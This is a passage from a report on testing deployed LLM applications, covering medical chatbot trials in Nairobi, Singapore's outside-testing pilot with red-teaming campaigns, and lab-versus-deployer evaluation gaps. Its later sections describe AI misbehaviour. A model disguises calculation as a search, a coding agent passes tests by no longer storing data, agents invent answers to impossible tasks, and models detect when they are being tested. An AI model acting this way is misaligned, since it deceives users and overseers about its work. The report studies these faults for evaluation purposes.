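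Exam-style tests can also make a product look worse than it is. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for medical questions, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the chatbot had to answer with a single letter and was not allowed to ask questions. OpenAI raised a similar objection, according to the health-care newsletter Daily Briefing (2026). More natural conversations improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, although free-text answers did slightly worse in one comparison. If ChatGPT Health improved by the same amount, most of the reported failures would remain.

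### Has the gap narrowed?

Later studies suggest that newer applications can get more information out of people. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google trial in which 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed their own symptoms with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, each with different instructions. One let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

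The four versions that interviewed the user were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one the user led. Versions with a standard list of medical questions included the right diagnosis in their first five suggestions 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, but this difference could be due to chance. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions, so a deployer could probably make a similar improvement by rewriting the system prompt.

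These accuracy figures come from participants who later reported a diagnosis from a health professional, fewer than one in ten of the total. The trial addressed the first problem in the Oxford study, that people leave out information. But the figures measure the accuracy of the chatbot's list, so they don't show whether participants understood the list or chose sensibly from it.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller study with a more recent model, in which 100 patients at a Boston clinic talked to Google's medical chatbot AMIE before an appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. But a doctor watched every conversation and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards, so the study can't show what patients would have done on their own.

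Trained users seem to get more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help, but when their first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched only 64.3% of the time.

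In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models and found that newer models were no better overall at judging urgency. The most accurate, at 74%, was o1-mini, which was already an old model by then.

The gap has therefore probably narrowed for applications that interview their users. Whether people now make better decisions is much less certain, because none of these studies repeats the Oxford design with a 2026 model. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, comes closest to that design. It compared a chatbot with ordinary internet search among 6,360 people and finished in July 2025.

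### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one means there is optional advice to read. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, though they can still ignore the advice.

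The first version, in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's reviewers audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct suggestions, problems that an audit of the answers alone would have missed.

Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically, and its staff tested and red-teamed the new version before release. They found that acknowledging one red alert could set off another, trapping the clinician in a series of pop-ups. The tool also gave too many red alerts about gaps in a patient's history, so they relaxed the threshold.

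*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which half of the clinicians at 15 clinics got the new version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The paper's headline count is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The early results were disappointing. Penda's staff sat with clinicians at every clinic and found that the tool had become slow because many people were now using it at once, a problem the pre-release tests had not revealed. Advice that arrived after the clinician had explained the treatment was hard to act on. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine.

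Penda rewrote the code so that replies took less than three seconds on average, and adjusted the alerts so that they no longer called for tests the clinics couldn't do. From March it coached clinicians, appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, and showed clinicians how their responses to alerts compared with their peers'. The software recorded alerts for all clinicians but displayed them to only one group. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The share later fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

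To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows how much lower the error rate was for clinicians who had it.

| Type of error | First month | From March, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
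| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

From March, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. GPT-4o was the underlying model in both periods, so a benchmark of GPT-4o would not have detected the change. The figures don't show how much of the change came from faster replies, better alerts, coaching or practice, because these all changed together. The first month's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were also small enough to be due to chance.

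The physicians judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more can improve those records more than it improves care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

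### Better notes, similar recoveries

A second trial at Penda looked more closely at patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

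Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial neither confirmed nor ruled out a modest benefit. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better with the tool, so a developer who had measured only the notes would have had good reason to expect healthier patients.

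Clinicians often did not follow the advice fully, which probably limited the benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought 716 of these decisions were unjustified. This trial added no incentives to use the tool.

A few patients may still benefit a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) carried an interview with Njeri, a Penda clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and a 14-day measure of treatment failure isn't designed to count such cases.

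### The cost of a field trial, and cheaper substitutes

Developers have good reasons to avoid field trials. A bad product could harm patients, and serious outcomes are so rare that a trial needs a very large number of patients to detect a change in how often they occur. In the second Penda trial, about 0.36% of patients without the tool went to hospital or died. By the formula used earlier for coding tasks, detecting a one-quarter reduction in that rate would take about 61,000 patients in each group, before allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues cite a similar estimate of more than 100,000 patients in total, and the organisations involved decided not to extend the trial.

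Even a small study can be slow. Brodeur and colleagues took from April to November 2025 to complete 100 conversations, and doubled the payment to patients partway through because recruitment lagged. Seven doctors shared the job of watching the chats. For safety or practical reasons, the study excluded people with mental health complaints, pregnant patients and anyone who had only a phone to chat on, though a wider release would probably include them all.

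Developers can test with people without involving patients, however. The Oxford participants acted out written scenarios, so bad advice couldn't harm them. The team paid each of the 1,298 participants £2.25, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in less than eight weeks. A deployer could learn a lot from even 50 people. A success rate of 34.5% would then have a margin of error of about 13 points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 95%. People acting out a headache aren't frightened or in pain, so these tests can't replace a field trial, but they can show that an assistant isn't ready for one.

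Simulated users are cheaper still, and researchers have tried to make them more realistic. *VeriSim* (2026) tests medical models on simulated patients who communicate imperfectly. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 69.2% for one large general model and from 58.0% to 33.5% for a small one. Human evaluators rated the realism of the conversations 4.05 out of 5. For *DischargeBench* (2026), a test for software that explains care to patients leaving hospital, two emergency physicians talked to 48 simulated patients. The physicians rated, among other things, whether each patient's language and memory matched its assigned education and recall.

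The main advantage of simulated users is that they can cover a wide range of situations and types of people. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test health chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India, producing nearly 6,000 turns of conversation. For hearing problems in South Africa, it combined 37 scenarios with five types of user, and some conversations covered attitudes to sign language and cochlear implants. A small team would struggle to recruit real people for every combination.

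A simulated conversation can be realistic and still give the wrong score. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulators attempted the same customer-service tasks with an agent. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard retail tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English, so a developer of a health chatbot for India should be especially careful about relying on them.

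A deployer can check its simulated users by giving the same scenarios to a few dozen people and comparing which scenarios go wrong for each group. If both groups fail on the same scenarios, the team can test later versions more cheaply with simulated users, and repeat the comparison after a major change. If not, a high score from thousands of simulated conversations is weak evidence that patients will be able to use the product.

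## Outside testers for seventeen deployers: Singapore's 2025 pilot

In most of the cases so far, the organisation behind a product also chose the tests. An outside tester may think of failures that the developers overlooked, but has to learn what the product is for and may not get to see how it works. Singapore tried outside testing on seventeen applications in the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025 and published their findings that May.

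In the main report, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) counts 17 deployers and 16 testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore. The deployers included an airport, a public hospital, several banks and a volunteer-run fact-checking service. Most applications summarised documents, answered questions from them or extracted facts, and 12 were for staff rather than the public. Some deployers and testers had already chosen each other, and the foundation matched the rest. Two deployers had two testers each, and one testing firm only gave advice.

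The pilot's rules required the tester to be independent of the organisation that had built or deployed the application, and to test the whole application, not just the model. Sixteen of the seventeen applications were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open to a limited group. The methods would work equally well before release, but the pilot provides little evidence about whether outside testers can stop a bad release.

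### Checking the facts behind a recommendation

Changi General Hospital had built an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel, and on the tissue removed during them. A fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and uses US guidelines to recommend follow-up. The hospital hoped to use the application widely without a person checking every summary. It had been scoring the summaries with a ready-made metric and wanted to know whether it could trust the score.

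The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consultancy SoftServe tested the steps separately, without needing an LLM judge. Hospital staff and medical experts prepared correct answers for about 100 anonymised past reports. The hospital also changed its prompt so that the application would list the eight facts in a machine-readable format. SoftServe's code compared each fact and the final recommendation with the experts' answers. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as code to check whether the recommendation followed from the facts the model had extracted.

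The model sometimes made the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong. Suppose a guideline calls for an early repeat examination if a patient has either one large polyp or many small ones. For a patient with both, the model could misread the size of the large polyp and still recommend the right date. Testing only the recommendation would miss this error, which could lead to the wrong date for another patient. The test was also flawed because SoftServe's code left out some unusual cases.

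The work took about 30 hours. The hospital and SoftServe concluded that 100 reports could not represent the variety of real ones, and experts had little time to label more. As with 100 informal chats, a perfect score on 100 randomly chosen reports would still allow an error rate of up to 3%. The hospital also couldn't easily build the coded guidelines into its product, because its platform could not run such code.

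### 160,000 questions without an explanation

Another deployer, a multinational insurer, has a public chatbot that gives road safety advice based on a document of about 200 pages. The insurer worried mainly that bad advice would damage its reputation. Its tester, Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's final replies. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025), the insurer did not tell Verify AI which model or added safeguards the chatbot used.

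Verify AI divided the document into chunks and had a language model write questions about each one. It used about 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 that went beyond the document and 50,000 adversarial ones. An LLM judge compared the meaning of each answer with the source text, while ordinary code checked the citations and counted refusals. Verify AI compared its LLM judges with human graders and relied on the most consistent judges, although Norman and colleagues found that a judge can make the same errors consistently.

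The chatbot often invented facts and refused many reasonable questions. Many answers that had been counted as inaccurate turned out to be refusals, which the insurer would fix differently from invented facts. It might loosen a safeguard to reduce refusals, whereas an invented rule could come from a failed search or from the model ignoring the right passage. Verify AI could not tell which, because it never saw the passages the search returned.

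More questions would not have solved this problem. The 10,000 questions covered 200 pages, an average of 50 per page, so many of them must have tested the same advice. SoftServe had only 100 reports, but it could trace a failure to a particular fact. The large test took little time or money, however. Verify AI spent about 38 hours and less than £1,000 on model use, and the insurer's technical team spent about eight hours in meetings.

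### Two testers at the airport

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions on topics such as check-in, transport and shops. The airport worked with two testers, PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI, and both examined only the chatbot's final replies. PRISM Eval did the red teaming, while Guardrails AI simulated ordinary and unusual conversations to look for invented answers, offensive language and unnecessary refusals.

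Guardrails AI generated about 100 conversations on each topic, using the airport's own documents. One automated judge split each reply into claims and checked whether those documents supported each one. Others looked for offensive language and for refusals where the documents contained an answer. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) explains that Guardrails AI revised the judges three or four times to match criteria it had discussed with the airport, and that people then checked a sample from every topic. The team also changed its priorities partway through, after seeing which problems recurred.

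Using the same documents to write the questions and grade the answers makes a large test possible, but the judge will accept answers that repeat outdated information in the documents, and the test is less likely to cover subjects the documents omit.

Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, argues in a guest article in the main report that trying prompts blindly is an impractical way to find rare failures. He says it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. This figure is much too low. By the formula used earlier for informal chats, 10,000 independent prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. The correct number strengthens Mohiuddin's argument, but a deployer that relied on 10,000 prompts would be far too confident after seeing no failures.

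### Red teaming with the deployer's help

Testers red-teamed seven of the seventeen applications, including some that only staff could use, although few deployers ranked security among their main risks. In one of the largest tests, PRISM Eval sent the airport's application, AskMax, about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six areas, including hate, violence and illegal activities. An LLM judge rated each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

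PRISM Eval reported how many steps, on average, were needed to get an undesirable reply. But there is no accepted standard for how many steps make a public chatbot safe enough, so the airport had to rely on its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with bare models, which is only a rough guide because AskMax filters questions and reviews its replies. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, had a similar difficulty. In its case report on Fourtitude, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) notes that the share of successful attacks is hard to interpret without something to compare it with.

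Ready-made attack collections were a poor guide to how well CheckMate would resist attacks. Volunteers run this service, which assesses suspicious messages sent to it on WhatsApp. Its tester, Advai, began with standard collections, then had experts write prompts specifically for CheckMate and used a language model to produce variations. Building the partly automated tests took 16 hours, and evaluation by people took 115. The AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) attributes much of CheckMate's resistance to its design, which limits what users can send, reviews inputs and outputs separately and doesn't allow long conversations. A deployer can therefore make an application harder to attack without changing the model.

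Deployers also contributed knowledge that outside testers probably lacked. Fourtitude supplied example prompts about religious, cultural and racial sensitivities in Malaysia, and its tester used them to create more. Tookitaki makes an assistant for investigating suspected money laundering, and its tester wrote prompts that would break the rules of that job, such as requests for another customer's personal information. A general collection of harmful prompts would probably contain few like these.

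### What to test, and what to test it with

Deciding what to measure took up much of the pilot and left little time for running tests. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, and many pairs spent a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS said on the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* page that the hard part was "knowing what tests to execute and how to interpret the results".

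Some pairs started with a long list of possible risks and rated each one, which is useful when a deployer has to justify its choices to a regulator. Others, including the airport, started with what worried the deployer most. This was often faster, but the deployer might have to justify the choice later. The most common concern was inaccurate or incomplete output, which fifteen deployers prioritized.

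The pairs then had to define their measures carefully. For example, "faithfulness" can mean that the source documents support an answer, or only that they don't contradict it. If the shop assistant from the kettle example promises a refund within three days and the policy gives no time limit, the answer is faithful only by the looser definition. A general summary score can also give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong number of polyps may make a medical summary useless.

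Thirteen of the seventeen pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Tookitaki had no client data for its test, so the testing firm Resaro created artificial cases for which it already knew the correct facts. The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) lists 400 cases for testing written summaries, including 100 in which Resaro introduced faults such as spelling mistakes and negative ages. Knowing the facts in advance makes grading easier, but the cases contain only the faults that someone thought to include. Resaro spent about 120 hours on the project and Tookitaki about 30.

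The foundation recommends testing intermediate steps where possible, especially in agents, and checking LLM judges against people. The main report's table lists 13 applications tested with LLM judges and 14 with human review, but its text gives these numbers the other way round. Either way, most testers used both. The case reports on the airport and the insurer omit how often judges and people agreed, so readers can't tell how well the checking worked.

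### How strong the evidence is

IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the test results, and the published case reports leave out the scores. Confidentiality probably made deployers more willing to take part and to let testers look for embarrassing faults. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing how many applications did badly or whether they improved. PRISM Eval's plan for the airport, for example, included a first test, a round of improvements and a follow-up, but the case report gives no before-and-after figures.

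The participants were volunteers, and a company that expected its product to fail had good reason to stay away. The testers also had services to sell. Guardrails AI (2025) ended its account of the airport project by inviting readers to book a demonstration. IMDA said at the launch that it wanted the pilot to help the market for outside AI testing grow. These interests are a reason for caution about the participants' calls for more testing and for accreditation. Some of their other findings are more credible because they don't help the testers' business, such as SoftServe's finding that simple code could do work that others give to an LLM judge.

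The pilot also had no comparison group, so we don't know whether a deployer's own staff would have found the same faults if they had spent another 50 hours looking. The pilot didn't measure whether two firms would reach the same verdict on one application, although participants named this as a goal for future standards. The airport's two testers both looked for hateful language, but they used different methods and their results are confidential.

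### The sandbox and Singapore's testing guidance

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, which opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Each pair of deployer and tester has up to three months to finish testing and write a public case report. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results are confidential and testers may charge. Regulators may observe if the participants agree, but the programme does not certify applications.

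By May 2026, the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). This total appears to include the pilot, because the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude and the technology company NCS returned for a second round, which suggests they found the first one useful. All three had a different tester the second time.

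The newer cases ran into some of the same problems. ST Engineering's AGILTrust analyses news and other media for misinformation, and the company wanted its analysis to be neutral. Standard safety tests check for obviously harmful content, so ST Engineering had to define faults such as alarmism and playing down a risk. Its tester, AIDX, then set up an LLM judge to apply those definitions. The AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* case report adds that when the application returned an empty analysis, AIDX could not always tell whether the cause was the model, the surrounding code or a safety filter. The two companies spent 47 working days on the project, including a week choosing and installing filters.

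Their main measure was the share of test cases that triggered none of the defined risks. A filter that blocked every analysis could score very well, so a deployer also needs to count how often the application still completes its task.

Resaro's test of LawNet AI, which answers lawyers' questions about Singapore law, showed that test data can require a lot of expert knowledge. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* explains that a newer court decision can replace an older one, and that a small change in a question can change the correct answer. A program that generates questions without allowing for these possibilities may mark a good answer wrong or accept an outdated one.

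IMDA also drew on the pilot to write a voluntary Starter Kit for testing LLM applications. It opened the kit for consultation in May 2025, and the kit now serves as the sandbox's baseline. At launch, the kit covered invented answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts. Sandbox participants don't have to follow it, but IMDA asks them to explain which parts they considered irrelevant.

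On 18 May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit testing firms. It would start in the third quarter of the year, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). Accreditation would help a hospital or a bank choose a competent tester. But it would apply to the firm, not the applications the firm tests, so a chatbot's owner could truthfully advertise a test by an accredited firm even if the chatbot had done badly.

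## Where lab tests and deployer tests diverge

When a hospital or bank rents a model, the lab has already tested it, often extensively. But the lab's results may not apply to the finished product, because the lab runs the model in a different harness, looks for different failures, and tests under conditions that differ from daily use. The deployer may therefore need to test more than its own documents, tools and instructions.

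### One model in four products

The best measurement of how much the harness matters comes from AlphaEval, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues were building when they surveyed startups. They spent about a month with each of seven companies and turned real work into 94 tasks. In one task, an agent picks six applicants from 24 CVs and is scored on how well its picks match the company's interview decisions. In another, it chooses from a spreadsheet of 2,000 circuit boards to meet written requirements at the lowest cost.

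The researchers gave the tasks to six models inside four commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the 14 combinations they tried.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.41 | 53.45 | 61.31 | 61.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.47 | 47.59 | 54.91 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.78 | – | 49.92 | – |
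| GLM-5 | 48.70 | 49.85 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.90 | 43.09 | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.89 | – | – | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher in GitHub Copilot than in Claude Code, and also did better in Copilot than in its own lab's product. Lu and colleagues conclude that the harness matters as much as the model, but their results support a weaker claim. The scores of the other three models they tested in two products changed by only about one point, while scores within Claude Code differed by as much as 25 points between models.

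On some tasks, the gap between harnesses is larger than the averages show. Opus 4.6 scored 70 in Claude Code and 46 in Codex on finance tasks, but 83 and 79 on procurement tasks. An investment firm would therefore have much more reason than a purchasing department to worry about which harness it uses. The study doesn't establish which part of a harness makes the difference. Formatting may be one factor, since some agents produced sensible analyses that scored badly because the next program in the company's workflow couldn't use them.

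Lu and colleagues ran only the best combination more than once. Their published 95% range for it, 62.6 to 66.2, is the average plus or minus one standard deviation. A proper 95% range from three runs extends about 4.5 points either side of the average, so Claude Code's lead over Copilot and Cursor could be luck. Its lead over Codex is less likely to be, unless Codex's scores vary far more from run to run. Opus 4.6 also did some of the grading, and a model may grade its own writing more favourably. That could inflate Opus's lead over other models, but it doesn't easily explain a gap between two products that were both running Opus.

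### Replaying real conversations

AlphaEval measures the quality of work. The best evidence on how the set-up affects safety comes from a method outlined in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Graders then look for bad behaviour in the replies. If the company releases the new model, the same graders measure how often that behaviour occurs in real use to check the forecast.

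*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They compared the replays with one kind of test from OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's safety testing. Those tests use old conversations that OpenAI chose because they had provoked bad behaviour.

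In 13 cases, both methods made a forecast and the real rate then changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 and the system-card tests in seven, which is about what chance would give. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would still appear between 6% and 13% of the time, so the result is promising but not conclusive. The replays also estimated the rate itself and were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

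Simply assuming that nothing would change did nearly as well as the replays. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. They were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories that changed most. Those are the ones a company most needs to know about, but it can't tell beforehand which they will be. The GPT-5.4 forecasts also included a correction that the researchers made to the test system after the model's release, although they finalized the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

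The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does a sum with its web browser while presenting this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations a second time. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the test system generated replies differently from the system that serves customers.

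So the same model behaved very differently in two of the same company's systems, at least in this respect. An outside deployer's product, with its own system prompt and tools, is probably further from the lab's test environment than ChatGPT was. Rates of bad behaviour also often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt may be part of the reason, but the study couldn't separate their effects from those of other changes.

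The study left out conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, which other companies use to access OpenAI's models. Its forecasts therefore apply to consumer ChatGPT and don't show how often a model would deceive the customers of a bank or an online shop that had built its own assistant.

Outsiders can't easily fill this gap because the conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a test of a public substitute, in which OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The public data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing a supplier.

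A deployer with its own logs is in a better position than an outside researcher. A shop could replay last month's conversations with a new model before switching to it, if its privacy rules allow this. Ordinary messages are easy to replay, but the new model mustn't issue real refunds during the test. OpenAI faced the same problem with coding agents and had another language model imitate their tools' replies. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair wrongly chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original code and records of past tool replies, that rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

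Replays are a poor way to find very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect them to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Replays also test only one reply at a time, so they can miss a fault that develops as the user and the new model respond to each other.

### Failures that neither side looks for

In its 2025 account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained that the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. It also checked whether its most capable models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. By contrast, the agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put output quality before security and relied on restricted access to keep their agents safe. Similarly, few deployers in Singapore's pilot ranked security among their main risks.

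Much of this division makes sense, because a shop can't judge whether a model could help make a weapon, and a lab doesn't know the shop's refund policy. But some failures involve no malicious user and don't lower a quality score, so both sides can easily miss them.

A deployer who checks only answers would often miss calculator hacking, for example, because the sum is usually simple enough for the model to get right. A test for malicious use wouldn't reveal it either, because nobody is attacking the model. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI's researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They later found that an automated review of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. That result is encouraging, but the review may still miss other faults, since this one was fairly common and the researchers tested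 for it in hindsight.

Impossible requests are another example. Some of AlphaEval's procurement problems had no solution because their constraints conflicted. In most responses, the agent made up a "best effort" answer instead of reporting the conflict. A deployer who tests only solvable problems would miss this fault, and a buyer might order parts that don't meet the requirements. A test for this is easy to write. A team can take a problem the agent can solve, add a condition that makes it impossible, and check whether the agent reports that there is no solution.

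Lab tests and deployer tests can also both miss prompt injection. A lab can train a model to resist hidden instructions, but only the deployer knows which emails, web pages and files its product will read. Yet very few of the open-source projects that Dai and colleagues examined tested for such attacks. Restricting access doesn't stop a poisoned document from changing an assistant's advice.

Labs have tested for a wider range of problems since 2025. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, replays of real conversations, and audits in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. These methods cover much more than malicious use, but deployers still need to look for faults that depend on their own documents and tools.

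### The database that stored nothing

Even a careful team can write tests that a useless product passes. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose task was to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the values. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program computed each expected value instead of looking it up.

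Krentsel and colleagues use this case to distinguish two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written down that the database must keep the values users supply, because it seemed too obvious. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in a test and those in real use ("model" here means a picture of the environment, not a language model). The test relied on predictable values, but real users store whatever they like.

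In their notation, an evaluator *E* accepts a program *P* if it meets the requirements *R* under the assumed conditions *M*:

$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}$$

The team wants *P* to satisfy people's intentions, *I*, in the real world, *W*. A pass is good evidence of that only if *R* is close to *I* and *M* is close to *W*. Even a mathematical proof that *P* meets *R* under *M* wouldn't establish either of those conditions. Fixing one mismatch also doesn't fix the other. Random test data would have exposed this agent's trick, but the written requirements would still have allowed any other trick that avoided storing data.

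Tests can also fail to check something the requirements already cover, a more ordinary problem that Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap. The GPT-4o update fits this description, because OpenAI's written principles discouraged sycophancy but none of its release tests measured it. A team can close this gap by adding the missing test.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can prove the other two gaps are closed. People often can't state what they want until they see something they dislike. For example, a shop may not realise that a person should approve large refunds until its assistant has paid out a four-figure sum. Nobody can list every condition a product will meet either, because customers, software and regulations keep changing. The researchers recommend using evidence from live use to revise the requirements and the tests, with people making the important decisions.

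A lab knows little about the shop's intentions or customers, so both gaps are likely to be wide when the lab's general tests are used in place of a test of the shop's assistant. The shop can write down its own rules and test with its own customers' questions. But the shop can still make the same kind of mistake as the database's developers, for example by testing only with polite, complete messages.

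The argument doesn't show how large the gaps usually are. For a tool that extracts dates from invoices, they may be small enough to ignore. The two categories are also broad enough to describe almost any failure after it has happened, so they are more useful as a checklist than for predicting where a product will fail.

In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, data scientist Lorica (2026) advises teams to hide some test cases from an agent while it works, so that it can't tailor its solution to them. After a failure in live use, Lorica recommends finding out whether the cause was a faulty program, incomplete requirements or unrealistic test conditions, and fixing that. Adding a second agent as a reviewer may help less than expected, because a reviewer that reads the same incomplete requirements can miss what the first agent missed.

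### Models that recognise a test

Lab tests can also differ from real use because the model can detect that it is being tested. In the replay study, OpenAI's researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete session records and asked whether each was a test. It classified 99% to 100% of the sessions from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py.

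These figures measure what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked. Models raise the subject less often unprompted, and the rate depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.2 reasoned that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 27% of sessions from tests for scheming and in 0.018% of real conversations. Such counts depend on models putting these thoughts into reasoning that people can read, which models may do less reliably in future. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in pre-release tests several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

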